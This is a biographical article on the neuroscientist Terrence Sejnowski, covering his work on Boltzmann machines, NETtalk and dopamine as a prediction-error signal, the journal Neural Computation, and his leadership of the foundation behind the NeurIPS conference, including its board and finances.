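# Terrence Sejnowski: building the institutions of neural computation, and his measured view of AI danger

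## Sejnowski's path to neural networks, and the terms of the debate

Terrence Sejnowski, born in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1947, is an American computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in San Diego. He uses mathematics and computer simulation to study how networks of nerve cells represent information and learn. In the early 1980s he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton invented the Boltzmann machine, an early method for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections. He later founded the journal *Neural Computation* and became president of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference.

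Sejnowski's career raises the questions of what he built, how much of present-day artificial intelligence rests on it, and why he is less alarmed by the technology he helped make possible than some of his oldest collaborators. One of them, Hinton, now warns that it may threaten human survival. Part of Sejnowski's answer is that ChatGPT reflects the intelligence of its user unless the user assigns it some other character, a view he gave in UC San Diego's *The Brains Behind Today's AI Revolution*, an interview about his work. He also said on a Salk Institute podcast that people can turn any technology to good or bad ends, and that AI, like other technologies, needs domestic rules and international treaties.

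Several terms in this dispute are often used loosely. A *neural network* is a system of simple connected units that learns from examples how strong each connection should be. These strengths are called *weights*. A *large language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and then usually trained further to hold conversations and do tasks. *Priming* is text that a person gives such a model before a question, which shapes the role the model takes and how it answers. Sejnowski's example is telling ChatGPT that it is the best diagnostician in the world before listing the symptoms. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is much narrower than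 "the risks of AI", which also include errors, biases and lost jobs.

### From physics to the brain

Sejnowski trained as a physicist, first at what is now Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland and then at Princeton, where he worked on general relativity. Progress in that field depended on detecting gravitational waves, which, he told the Salk podcast, took another 40 years. Meanwhile, he was taking classes in biology and psychology and learning how barn owls locate sounds and how birds acquire their songs. The Scientist's *Physics Meets the Brain* traces his change of direction to his qualifying examination, which covered all of physics in a week. He read books about the brain as a break from cramming and noticed that neuroscientists could not yet answer questions as basic as how the brain stores a memory.

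Sejnowski took his doctorate in 1978 under John Hopfield, a physicist whose interests were moving towards biology. Sejnowski's thesis, on a mathematical model of interacting neurons, led to an idea called the "skeleton filter", which he described in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. At any moment only a few of a network's neurons are active enough to pass signals on, and together they act as a simple filter on the input. A different active subset makes a different filter, so one fixed set of connections can do many jobs.

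The same year he took a ten-week laboratory course in neurobiology at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. In *The Deep Learning Revolution*, a lecture at Woods Hole that shares its title with his book, Sejnowski (2018) called that summer his real transition from theoretical physicist to neuroscientist. From 1979 to 1981 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Medical School with Stephen Kuffler, who had been the first to record from single output cells of the cat's retina. He joined the biophysics department of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 1982 and moved to San Diego in 1988.

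Sejnowski met Hinton in 1979, at a workshop in San Diego that Hinton had helped to organise. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two psychologists with similar interests, also attended. No society or journal for neural networks existed at the time, and Sejnowski remembers the participants as isolated researchers and outliers. He and Hinton were convinced that they could solve a problem most of their colleagues had given up on.

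### The Boltzmann machine

The problem went back to the perceptron, a learning device that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt had a rule for adjusting the weights after each mistake. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a proof that such a device can separate two classes only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, divides them. It cannot even learn the rule "one or the other but not both". Adding *hidden units* between input and output would remove the limit, but nobody knew how to train them, because the network's errors did not show which of its many weights to change. Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find a method. According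 to Sejnowski, their opinion was enough to cut off money and jobs for the whole field.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, gave the full account of a way round. Their network consists of units that are either on (1) or off (0), joined in pairs by links that have the same weight in both directions. A positive weight means that two units tend to support each other, a negative weight that they tend to exclude each other. Every combined state of the network has a single number attached to it, its energy:

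E = −(sum over all pairs of w × s₁ × s₂) − (sum over all units of b × s)

Here w is the weight between two units, s₁ and s₂ are their states, and b is a unit's *bias*, its own tendency to be on. The network has low energy when units that support each other are on together. Hopfield had published a network with this kind of energy in 1982, but its units changed state only when that lowered the energy, so the network got stuck in the first dip it reached. Ackley and his co-authors added chance. Each unit adds its bias to the weighted signals from its neighbours and switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−sum/T)). T works like temperature. When T is high, the units switch almost at random, and when it is low, they nearly always take the state with less energy. Starting hot and cooling slowly lets the network escape shallow dips and settle in a deep one.

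If the network runs for long enough at a fixed temperature, it reaches an equilibrium in which the probability of any combined state is proportional to exp(−E/T). Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, after which the machine is named. This distribution also makes learning possible, because it relates the probability of each state to the weights by a simple formula.

Learning has two phases. In the first, the examples hold the *visible* units, those that represent data, in fixed states while any hidden units settle, and one counts how often each pair of units is on together. Call that fraction p. In the second phase the network runs freely with no data at all, and the same count gives p′. The rule for every weight is then:

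change in w = ε × (p − p′)

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. If two units are on together more often in the data than in the free run, the weight between them grows, and if less often, it shrinks.

The smallest case has two visible units, a weight of 1, no biases and T = 1. It has four possible states.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
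| off | off | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| on | on | −1 | 2.718 | 0.475 |

The last probability is e/(3 + e), or about 0.475. Suppose that in the data both units are on 80% of the time. Each step increases the weight by ε times the difference between the two probabilities, 0.80 − 0.475 = 0.325, so with ε at 0.1 the weight goes from 1 to about 1.03. The steps shrink as the difference does, and the weight stops growing at about 2.48, when the free-running network also has both units on 80% of the time. The network then matches the data completely only if the remaining 20% of the data is divided evenly among the other three states. Otherwise the biases also have to change, by a similar rule.

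The rule changes each weight using only the behaviour of the two units it joins, but Ackley and colleagues proved that the changes together reduce an overall measure of the distance between the network's statistics and those of the data. The same rule applies to hidden units, so a network can learn regularities that no set of pairwise links among the visible units could capture, such as a requirement that an even number of three units be on.

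Sejnowski is prouder of this paper than of any other because of its parallels with biology. A brain could plausibly change a connection according to the joint activity of the two cells it joins, and the free-running phase seemed to him and Hinton like a kind of sleep, which the network needed to calibrate itself. The resemblance to a brain is limited, since a typical synapse carries signals one way, while the machine's links carry them both ways with equal strength. The method was also impractical. With hidden units it could settle on a poor solution, it had worked in simulation only on simple cases, and the 1985 paper calls it "very slow" because the network must reach equilibrium many times before each change of weights.

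The inventors were nonetheless addressing AI researchers from the start. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) presented the machine at the field's national conference in Washington. *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* argued that some intelligent behaviour needs enormous computing power, and that the brain gets this power from many parts working at once, not from fast parts. Three years later Rumelhart and McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the volumes that made neural networks a movement in psychology and computer science. Hinton and Sejnowski's chapter on learning and relearning in Boltzmann machines showed that a damaged network loses its abilities gradually and recovers them quickly. The same volumes contained a rival method, *back-propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams. It compares the network's output with the correct answer and passes the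 error backwards layer by layer, so that each weight can be adjusted to reduce the error. Back-propagation needs no equilibrium and no sleep, and Sejnowski used it for his next success.

### NETtalk

English spelling makes a good test of learning because it is full of rules with exceptions: the *a* in "gave" and "brave" is long, and in "have" it is not. Commercial speech machines of the 1980s dealt with this by means of hand-written rules and a large table of irregular words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, replaced both with a network that they called NETtalk. (They tried Boltzmann learning on the task too, but published only the results from back-propagation.)

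The network took seven letters at a time as input and had to output the sound, or phoneme, of the middle one. Each letter position had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Of the output units, 21 represented features of articulation, such as the position in the mouth, and five represented stress and syllable boundaries. The network had 18,629 adjustable weights. A commercial synthesiser, DECtalk, turned the phonemes into audible speech.

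One set of training data was a transcript of 1,024 words of a first-grader's informal talk. After 50 passes through it, the network chose 95% of the phonemes correctly. It got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, which were not in the training data, so it had not just memorised the text. The way the network's speech developed made the demonstration memorable. At first it distinguished vowels from consonants but used the same vowel for all vowels and the same consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. Then it produced word-like strings, and after ten passes a listener could understand it.

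The other source was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82% of phonemes correct on the 1,000 most common words, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The larger network then scored 77% on the whole dictionary without further training and 90% after five passes through it. Sejnowski later widened the window to 11 letters, trained on 18,000 words and scored 92% on 2,000 held-out words in unpublished work, according to notes on the data set at ibiblio.

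All these percentages count phonemes, and a word is correct only if every phoneme in it is correct. If errors were independent, a network that got 90% of phonemes right would pronounce a six-phoneme word perfectly only about half the time. Sejnowski and Rosenberg themselves pointed out that they had chosen the coding of letters and sounds in advance, and that children learn to talk before they learn to read, so they did not offer NETtalk as a good model of how a child learns to read.

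They were more interested in the network's internal representations than in its score. They estimated that its weights held about 80,000 bits of information, against nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary, so it must have been relying on regularities in English. They then trained three networks from different random starting points. The weights were completely different, but in each network the patterns of activity among the hidden units fell into the same main groups, with vowels wholly separate from consonants. They concluded that a wiring diagram of single synapses may reveal little about what a neural circuit does, and that neuroscientists should look at groups of cells.

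In the conversation with Hanson, Sejnowski said that in the 1980s he could not have imagined what a network with billions of weights would do. He had learned from NETtalk that one small architecture could absorb both the rules and the exceptions of one part of language, but neither he nor anyone else could tell from it how far that would go with more computing power.

### The fly and the supercomputer

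Most AI researchers at the time thought learning from the brain was the wrong approach. They wrote programs using logic, rules and symbols, and their stock reply was that nobody ever built an aeroplane by studying feathers. Sejnowski answers that the Wright brothers did study birds, whose gliding gave them ideas for the shape of a wing. He likewise hoped to take general principles from the brain (many simple units, dense connections, learning) without copying it cell by cell.

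He made the point most sharply at MIT, the home of Minsky's laboratory. As he recounts in *The Deep Learning Revolution*, he pointed out a fly to AI researchers there. With only 100,000 neurons, it could see, fly, navigate, find food and reproduce. He suggested that something was wrong if the university's supercomputer, which was very expensive and used enormous power, could do none of this.

The audience had some reason to feel the jab. In the 1960s, researchers at the MIT laboratory gave a large part of the problem of computer vision to their summer workers because they thought seeing must be easy. Sejnowski had heard a version in which the job went to a single graduate student, and he long thought it was a legend. When he asked Minsky about it in 2006, Minsky corrected him, saying they had given the job to undergraduates.

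The remark about the fly reflects two convictions. The first is that engineers would do well to look at how nature solved problems such as vision, because nature offers the only proof that they can be solved. Sejnowski believes that the past decade has vindicated this view. It has for learning from examples in large networks, but the record is more mixed for the closer analogy with biology, because the methods that won depend on sending errors backwards through the network, which he himself regards as not very biological. The second conviction is that intelligence belongs to a creature that has to keep itself alive. By that standard, a machine that calculates superbly but cannot feed or reproduce itself is missing most of what matters, and someone who holds that view will be slow to fear a program because it talks well. But evolution did make a self-sufficient animal out of 100,000 slow cells,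 so the example of the fly doesn't rule out engineers building one too.

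## The Salk laboratory and the journal Neural Computation

By 1988 neural networks had a working training method and a few striking demonstrations, but almost no permanent institutions. Sejnowski spent the next decades building several. In 1988 he moved to the Salk Institute in La Jolla, San Diego, where he set up the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory. Two years later the neighbouring University of California campus opened the Institute for Neural Computation, which he came to direct. In 2004 he also took charge of the Crick-Jacobs Center, Salk's centre for theoretical and computational biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that funds selected scientists for years at a time instead of single projects, supported him from 1991 to 2018.

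### The laboratory in La Jolla

In *Computational Neuroscience* (1989), Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland wrote that the field's ultimate aim was to explain how the brain uses electrical and chemical signals to process information. They conceded that the aim was old, but said that biologists now knew more about the brain, computers could simulate larger systems, and simplified models of large networks had supplied new ideas.

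The laboratory has pursued that aim at very different scales. In Neuronline's *Q&A With a Computational and Theoretical Neuroscience Pioneer*, Sejnowski described how his group used electron-microscope reconstructions to find that synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, come in more than 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse could therefore store nearly five bits of information, about ten times as much as earlier estimates allowed. At a much larger scale, his group used recordings from epilepsy patients to study sleep spindles, short bursts of rhythm in the sleeping brain, and found that they travel around the cortex in circles instead of occurring everywhere at once. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and spent his last decades at the Salk Institute, once warned Sejnowski not to become too fond of a model. Crick told him that a model's use was to help design the experiment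 that "gives the game away".

*The Computational Brain*, which Sejnowski published in 1992 with the philosopher Patricia Churchland, made the case for models to a wider audience. Its main evidence, he told UC San Diego, was that units in trained networks responded much like neurons in brains, each making a small contribution to a task that many of them shared. In 1988, for example, he and Sidney Lehky built a network and trained it to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. Its hidden units came to respond best to bars and edges, like cells in the visual cortex. Physiologists had thought such cells detected edges, but the network showed that a cell with that response might have a different function. It did not show that the brain learns as the network did, since different learning methods can produce similar units.

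The Institute for Neural Computation brought the same approach to the university. In *From the Directors*, Sejnowski and Cauwenberghs trace it to the campus's Institute for Cognitive Science, where Rumelhart's group developed its models in the 1980s. They describe the new institute's purpose as a new science of computation based on the parallel, adaptive architecture of nervous systems. In practice it became an umbrella organization for laboratories that build brain-like chips, record from moving people and study how children learn. Sejnowski was still its co-director in November 2025, when it marked its 35th anniversary with a day of talks, including his own on "Brains and AI" (Institute for Neural Computation, 2025).

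Sejnowski has influenced neuroscience as much through the people he trained as through his own papers. Peter Dayan, a mathematician by training, and Read Montague, a biophysicist, were both postdoctoral fellows at the Salk Institute in the early 1990s. Dayan later directed the Gatsby unit for theoretical neuroscience in London, then moved to a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. In 2017 he shared the Brain Prize for work on how the brain learns from reward. Montague scanned people's brains while they gambled, traded and bargained, and helped found the field of neuroeconomics. Alexandre Pouget, who joined the laboratory as a doctoral student in 1988, is now a professor in Geneva. His best-known idea is that populations of neurons represent probabilities, which lets the brain weigh uncertain evidence much as a statistician would. He also co-founded Cosyne, the main conference on computational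 neuroscience, in 2004, and the International Brain Laboratory in 2016, the latter with partners including Zachary Mainen, another former student of Sejnowski's. Some of these people would have done well anywhere, and a famous laboratory can choose among strong applicants, but Dayan and Montague developed their best-known idea at Salk with Sejnowski.

He also helped decide what research the United States government would fund. He was one of the neuroscientists and engineers who proposed a Brain Activity Map, a plan to record from very large numbers of neurons at once. The plan became the template for the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced on 2 April 2013. Sejnowski then sat on the committee that advised the director of the National Institutes of Health on the initiative. The committee's report, *BRAIN 2025*, came out in June 2014, and the agency has used it to set priorities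 among projects. The report treats theory and modelling as essential to the programme from the start, a view Sejnowski had been pressing since the 1980s.

### Dopamine as an error signal

A network like NETtalk learns by being given the right answer every time. A fly or a monkey instead has to try something and see whether food arrives some time later. Learning from such rewards and penalties is called *reinforcement learning*. Its central difficulty is delay, because the animal has to work out which of the many things that happened before the food led to the reward.

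Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, proposed that the brain deals with this by using dopamine, a chemical that a small group of midbrain cells releases over wide areas. They started from recordings that Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had made in monkeys. In one experiment, a monkey chose when to reach into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple. More than 80% of the dopamine neurons fired a burst when the monkey's hand touched food, but not when the hand moved or touched a bare wire. For other trials, the experimenters first trained the monkey to reach when the box's door opened. In those trials, 77% of the neurons fired when the door opened and did not respond to the food.

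So the cells' firing did not simply signal reward or signs of reward. In another task, one light showed the monkey which of two levers to press, and a second light showed when to press it. After training, the neurons responded to the second light if the delay between the lights varied at random from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, but not if it was always exactly one second. If the monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, a neuron's firing fell below its normal rate at about the time the juice would have come.

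One idea covers all these cases, and it came from computer science. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed a method called *temporal difference learning*, which attaches a value to each moment. The value is the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

value now = next reward + γ × (the reward after that) + γ² × (the one after that) + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Everything after the first term is just γ times the value of the next moment. If the learner's predictions are right, then, the value of the current moment equals the next reward plus γ times the next value. Any mismatch is an error, and the learner can calculate it at once, without waiting to see how everything turns out:

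error = reward + γ × (next value) − (current value)

The learner then raises the value it assigns to the previous moment if the error is positive and lowers it if negative. Montague and colleagues identified this error with the firing of dopamine neurons. Firing above the normal rate means that events are going better than expected, firing below it means they are going worse, and an unchanged rate means they are going as predicted.

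A small example shows how the signal moves. In each trial, a light comes on, there is a pause, and then juice worth 1 arrives. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays at 0. The light and the pause both start at value 0, γ is 0.9, and each error changes a value by half the error's size.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error at the pause | Error when the juice is due |
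|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

On the first trial the juice is a surprise, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the light to the pause gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light. In the end the pause has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9. The only surprise left is the light, with an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the fall in firing that Schultz had recorded.

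The simulation in the 1996 paper had the same form but used more steps and left out the discount. A light came on at step 41 and a reward followed at step 54. Over about 60 trials, the largest error moved from step 54 to step 41. During this shift, the error was spread thinly over the intervening steps, as in the middle column of the table, so an experimenter might see a burst at the reward early in training and one at the light later, but none moving backwards between them. The model also reproduced the puzzling result with two lights. The error at the second light vanished with training when that light came exactly ten steps after the first, but some error always remained when the gap varied between nine and eleven steps, because the second light's timing could not be predicted exactly.

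Fitting existing recordings is a weak test of a model, but Montague and his co-authors also made new predictions. If an animal had learned to expect a reward 50 steps after a cue and it came after 25, they predicted a burst of firing at the new time and a dip at the old one. In 1998 Schultz's laboratory reported recordings with early rewards. The burst appeared but the dip did not, as if the early reward had cancelled the expectation. The model used a separate set of signals for every step after the cue, which the three had borrowed for simplicity and did not defend as biology. They had already noted that the dip, unlike the burst, depended on the details of this scheme. The neurons also fire for a while at things that are merely new, which an error in predicted reward alone does not explain. The central claim survived these difficulties better than the particular model of timing did.

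They also tested the theory on choices in a card game. A player picks cards from two decks, A and B, and the payoff of each deck depends on how many of the last 40 cards came from A. The best long-run policy is to take about 80% of cards from A, but a player who follows the immediate payoffs settles well below that. The model settled at between 30% and 41%, whatever its starting point or learning rate. In preliminary experiments, most people did much the same, and only a minority found the better policy. Learning from prediction errors can thus lead to systematically poor choices, apparently in people too. The paper also applies the model to addiction. Cocaine prolongs the action of dopamine, which in the model could amount to a falsely large positive prediction error. Cues associated with the drug then come to predict too much reward, and when they appear without the drug, dopamine release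 falls below its normal level.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, put the discounted formula beside three recordings from a single neuron, made when juice was unexpected, when it was predicted and when it was predicted but did not arrive. Sejnowski did not co-write that article. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society credits the two papers with giving a big boost to the study of how the brain predicts and responds to rewards. Both papers built on earlier work by the Salk group, which had published a first sketch of the idea in 1992 and applied it to foraging bees in 1995.

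Sutton and Barto drew on experiments with animals to design an algorithm, and neuroscientists then found what looked like the algorithm's error signal inside an animal. For Sejnowski this was evidence that engineers and brains had reached the same solution, and it led to his later emphasis on reinforcement learning. He also worked on programs that learned to play games. He and Gerald Tesauro had published a network that learned backgammon from moves rated by an expert, and in 1994, according to the bibliography of the Chess Programming Wiki, he, Dayan and Nicol Schraudolph applied temporal difference learning to the board game Go. Their program was weak. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and Sejnowski told Neuronline that the match showed the power of reinforcement learning combined with deep networks. That is fair, but AlphaGo's reinforcement learning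 came from Sutton and Barto's work in computer science rather than from the dopamine paper, which gave people a reason to think that such methods were on the right track.

### A journal for two audiences

A paper like the one on dopamine would have been hard to publish in the mid-1980s. Stephen Grossberg had been building mathematical models of the brain since the 1950s. In *Towards building a neural networks community*, Grossberg (2010) recalled with some bitterness that the editors of *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review* used to return his papers without review, saying they did not publish "that sort of thing". Engineering journals had no reason to publish a model of a monkey's midbrain either.

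Grossberg acted on this before Sejnowski did, founding a journal called *Neural Networks* and an accompanying society in 1987. The journal's first issue, which dblp's *Neural Networks, Volume 1* dates to 1988, included a paper Sejnowski had written with Paul Gorman. Wallich's *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field* described a "custody battle" between two bodies that each wanted to run the new field's conferences and publish its journals. Sejnowski took *Neural Computation* to MIT Press, a university publisher, and kept it independent of both societies.

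His announcement appeared in AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list for AI researchers, in August of that year, with the first issue promised for the following spring. He described "twin scientific and engineering challenges", understanding the brain and building computers, and said that the journal would highlight problems and techniques common to both. The fields he listed ranged from neuroscience and linguistics to robotics and chip design. The journal differed most from its rivals in the length of its papers. He ruled out long research articles and limited research reports to 2,000 words, four figures and ten citations, and reviews to 5,000 words. Another new journal advertised in the same issue, on databases, invited papers of 25 to 35 pages. Short papers suited a young field in which results went out of date quickly and readers from one discipline had little patience with the details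 of another.

Every manuscript went to Sejnowski, who had 37 action editors. Authors could suggest an editor, and each accepted paper appeared with the name of the one who had handled it. The list of editors shows that he was serious about reaching both audiences. It included Hinton, McClelland and Barto, but also physiologists such as Stephen Lisberger, who studied eye movements in monkeys, and physicists from Bell Laboratories and Xerox. Gail Carpenter, Grossberg's closest collaborator, was on it too, which suggests that the rivalry between organisations was not very strong among the scientists.

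The journal's best-known papers are mostly about machine learning. In its first year, Yann LeCun and six colleagues at Bell Laboratories reported a network that read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Each small feature detector used the same weights at every position in the image, so the network could recognise a stroke anywhere after learning it in one corner, and it had far fewer separate weights to learn. It misread 5% of about 2,000 digits not used in training. Networks of this design, now called convolutional networks, later came to dominate computer vision. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton described a "mixture of experts", in which several small networks specialise in different parts of a task and another network learns which of them to use. Many large language models now use a descendant of this method, because it lets a model have more weights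 without using all of them for every word.

Sejnowski's own most influential paper in the journal, written with his postdoctoral fellow Anthony Bell, came out in 1995. It described a way to separate mixed voices, which people at a party do without effort. In the paper's problem, ten people speak while ten microphones each pick up a different, unknown blend of their voices. Bell and Sejnowski passed the blends through a network and adjusted its weights so that the outputs carried as much information as possible. Outputs that repeat each other waste capacity, so the rule reduces the overlap until each output carries a single voice. The method, one form of *independent component analysis*, worked for up to ten speakers. It needs at least as many microphones as speakers, and at most one of the sources may have a bell-shaped distribution. Neuroscientists soon used it to separate the brain activity,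 eye blinks and muscle noise that are blended in recordings from scalp electrodes. Sejnowski's laboratory built it into EEGLAB, a free program that became a standard tool for such recordings.

Two later papers dealt with weaknesses in the methods of the 1980s. In networks that process sequences, the error signal fades or explodes as it passes back through many steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this problem in their 1997 paper on *long short-term memory*. They gave the network memory cells that hold a value unchanged, with gates that learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it, so the network could link events more than 1,000 steps apart. Speech recognition and machine translation relied on this design for years. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh returned to the Boltzmann machine. They removed the links between units of the same layer, replaced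 the long wait for equilibrium with a short run (a shortcut Hinton had published in the journal in 2002), and trained a deep network one layer at a time. Their *deep belief net* misread only 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits. It helped persuade sceptical researchers that networks with many layers were worth another try, although they later found that they could train such networks without it.

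None of this proves that the journal caused the advances. LeCun's group and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also presented versions of their work at what is now the NeurIPS conference, and *Neural Networks* would have been open to all of them. Five or six papers picked in hindsight are also not typical of the journal, whose impact factor, roughly the number of citations a recent article receives in a year, was a respectable but unexceptional 3.3 in 2021. Sejnowski can fairly claim that he gave work that fell between disciplines a place where competent people would read it before it was fashionable. Long short-term memory is one example, since few people took much notice of it for a decade. He was also willing to drop his own rules on length. His paper with Bell runs to 31 pages and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's to 46, many times the limit he had once been determined to enforce.

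Machine learning researchers then came to prefer conferences to journals. A conference decides on a paper within months and gives it an audience soon afterwards, while a journal may take a year or more over revisions. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, appeared at a conference in 2017. *Neural Computation* turned towards the brain. In an editorial that opened the January issue, Sejnowski (2015) tied the journal to the BRAIN Initiative, which he expected to increase the amount of neuroscience data a thousandfold within ten years. He invited papers on analysing recordings, tracing wiring diagrams and modelling molecules. The same issue still included a paper on training deep belief nets faster, alongside several on the firing patterns of neurons. The journal has kept this mixture. dblp's *Neural Computation, Volume 37* lists a comparison of human error-based learning with current reinforcement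 learning algorithms, as well as work on computing with high-dimensional codes.

Sejnowski has continued to publish in the journal, including a 2023 article on whether language models mirror their users and a 2026 study, written with four co-authors, of how chemicals like dopamine can make one network produce several behaviours. The encyclopedia entry *Neural Computation (journal)* still named him as editor-in-chief in March 2026, 37 years after the first issue. He probably still holds the post, but the entry's source is an MIT Press page from 2023.

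## Leading the foundation behind the NeurIPS conference

Sejnowski founded the journal *Neural Computation*, but others started the NeurIPS conference, and he later took over its leadership. The conference grew out of a yearly invitation-only meeting on neural networks that Caltech and Bell Laboratories held at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah. In 1986 participants in that meeting proposed a second one, open to anyone who worked on neural networks in brains or machines.

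The first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems took place in Denver the following year. Edward Posner, an information theorist at Caltech, was the general chair, and his colleague Yaser Abu-Mostafa ran the programme. Abu-Mostafa's account, Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, shows how much was improvised. The organisers had planned to meet in Boulder but moved at the last minute. The conference's name includes "information processing" instead of "computation" because the sponsor was a society of information theorists, in which Posner had good connections. The organisers also nearly changed the name because people had used the acronym NIPS as an insult, and their successors had a painful argument over it in 2018.

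Abu-Mostafa invited two people to speak first, the chip designer Carver Mead for the engineering side and Sejnowski for the biological side. The papers in ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* also cover both sides. One models how the visual cortex maps the orientation of edges, and another, by Mead, Christof Koch and two colleagues, describes networks of resistors that compute motion. In the same Caltech account, Abu-Mostafa recalls being so strict that he wanted to reject a paper by one of the organisers, until Posner told him that "you can't go through life like this". The meeting was a great success, and the two men asked Sejnowski to organise the next one.

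Posner later established the foundation that runs the conference, according to Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. The tax return reproduced in Siviq's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc* gives the year as 1992. Posner died in 1993, and Sejnowski has led the foundation since. Some biographical notes call him its chairman, but the foundation calls him president in NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2019* and *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026*.

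### Permanent officers and temporary chairs

The president and the board manage what continues from year to year, such as the conference's name, money and legal obligations. Volunteers run each year's meeting. A general chair has overall charge, and program chairs decide how to review the papers and which to accept. Under them, each area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, limited to 18 in 2017 (Synced, 2017).

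These temporary posts carry real power. In 2026, for example, the workshop chairs accepted 102 of 477 proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). They invited 1,021 reviewers, of whom 353 agreed, and considered both the reviews and the balance of subjects when choosing. They also made new rules limiting each workshop to eight organisers and each person to two proposals.

New chairs can also examine what earlier ones took for granted, and they may be quicker than a permanent editor to publish unflattering results about their own decisions. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate sets of reviewers. If each set had accepted 22% of papers at random, the second would have rejected 78% of the papers the first accepted. It actually rejected about 60%, which is closer to chance than to full agreement. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment and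 found that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The board changes more slowly. Former general chairs fill its seats and so help oversee later conferences. Of the nine ordinary members in 2019, only Cortes, who works at Google, remained in 2026, and the other eight had moved to an advisory board. Half of the twelve ordinary members in 2026 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Sejnowski and his fellow officers, the treasurer Marian Stewart Bartlett (now at Apple) and the secretary Michael Mozer (now at Google DeepMind), held the same posts in 2026 as in 2019. The executive director of those years, Mary Ellen Perry, also worked at the Salk Institute, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2020*.

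The foundation has no members in the legal sense, so the researchers who submit papers and pay to attend do not elect its board. The main limit on a small permanent group is therefore that the conference chairs change every year. Sejnowski has been president for 33 years, which would be alarming if the president chose the papers. Every manuscript went to him when his journal started, but the people who choose the conference's papers change each year.

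### The money

The officers are unpaid, and the foundation had no employees in the year to May 2024. It spent $8.0 million that year, including about $1.1 million on outside managers and $5.7 million directly on the meeting. Registration fees made up 61% of its income, contributions a quarter, and investments most of the rest. The public tax return omits the donors' names, but technology companies have long sponsored the conference.

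ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc* has figures from 2012 onwards. The financial year ends in May, so each year's figures include the conference held the previous December.

| Conference | Total income | Conference fees | Contributions | Net assets the following May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $0.9m | $0.8m | $0.1m | $1.3m |
| 2016 | $3.4m | $2.6m | $0.8m | $3.3m |
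| 2019 | $9.5m | $5.3m | $3.7m | $12.1m |
| 2021 (online) | $1.3m | $1.2m | $0 | $12.7m |
| 2023 | $10.8m | $6.6m | $2.7m | $17.1m |

The reserve helped when the pandemic moved the conference online. The foundation lost about $494,000 in the year to May 2022 and could easily afford it. According to Siviq, annual income had reached $15.2 million by May 2025, and net assets had reached $22.3 million, more than two years' spending. Board members see the tax return before it is filed and sign a conflict-of-interest policy every year. But no independent accountant audited or reviewed the accounts for the year to May 2024, which is surprising for an organisation of this size. Some of the money helps people who could not otherwise afford to travel to the conference. The foundation also supports teaching, and in 2026 it chose six projects from 134 applications, according to its October newsletter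 (NeurIPS, 2026).

### How machine learning took over

As late as 2001, NeurIPS advertised a "highly selective" meeting with a single track, so everyone could hear the same talks in the same room. The workshops took place at a nearby ski resort, and continued to be held at ski resorts until 2013, when the conference became too big for them.

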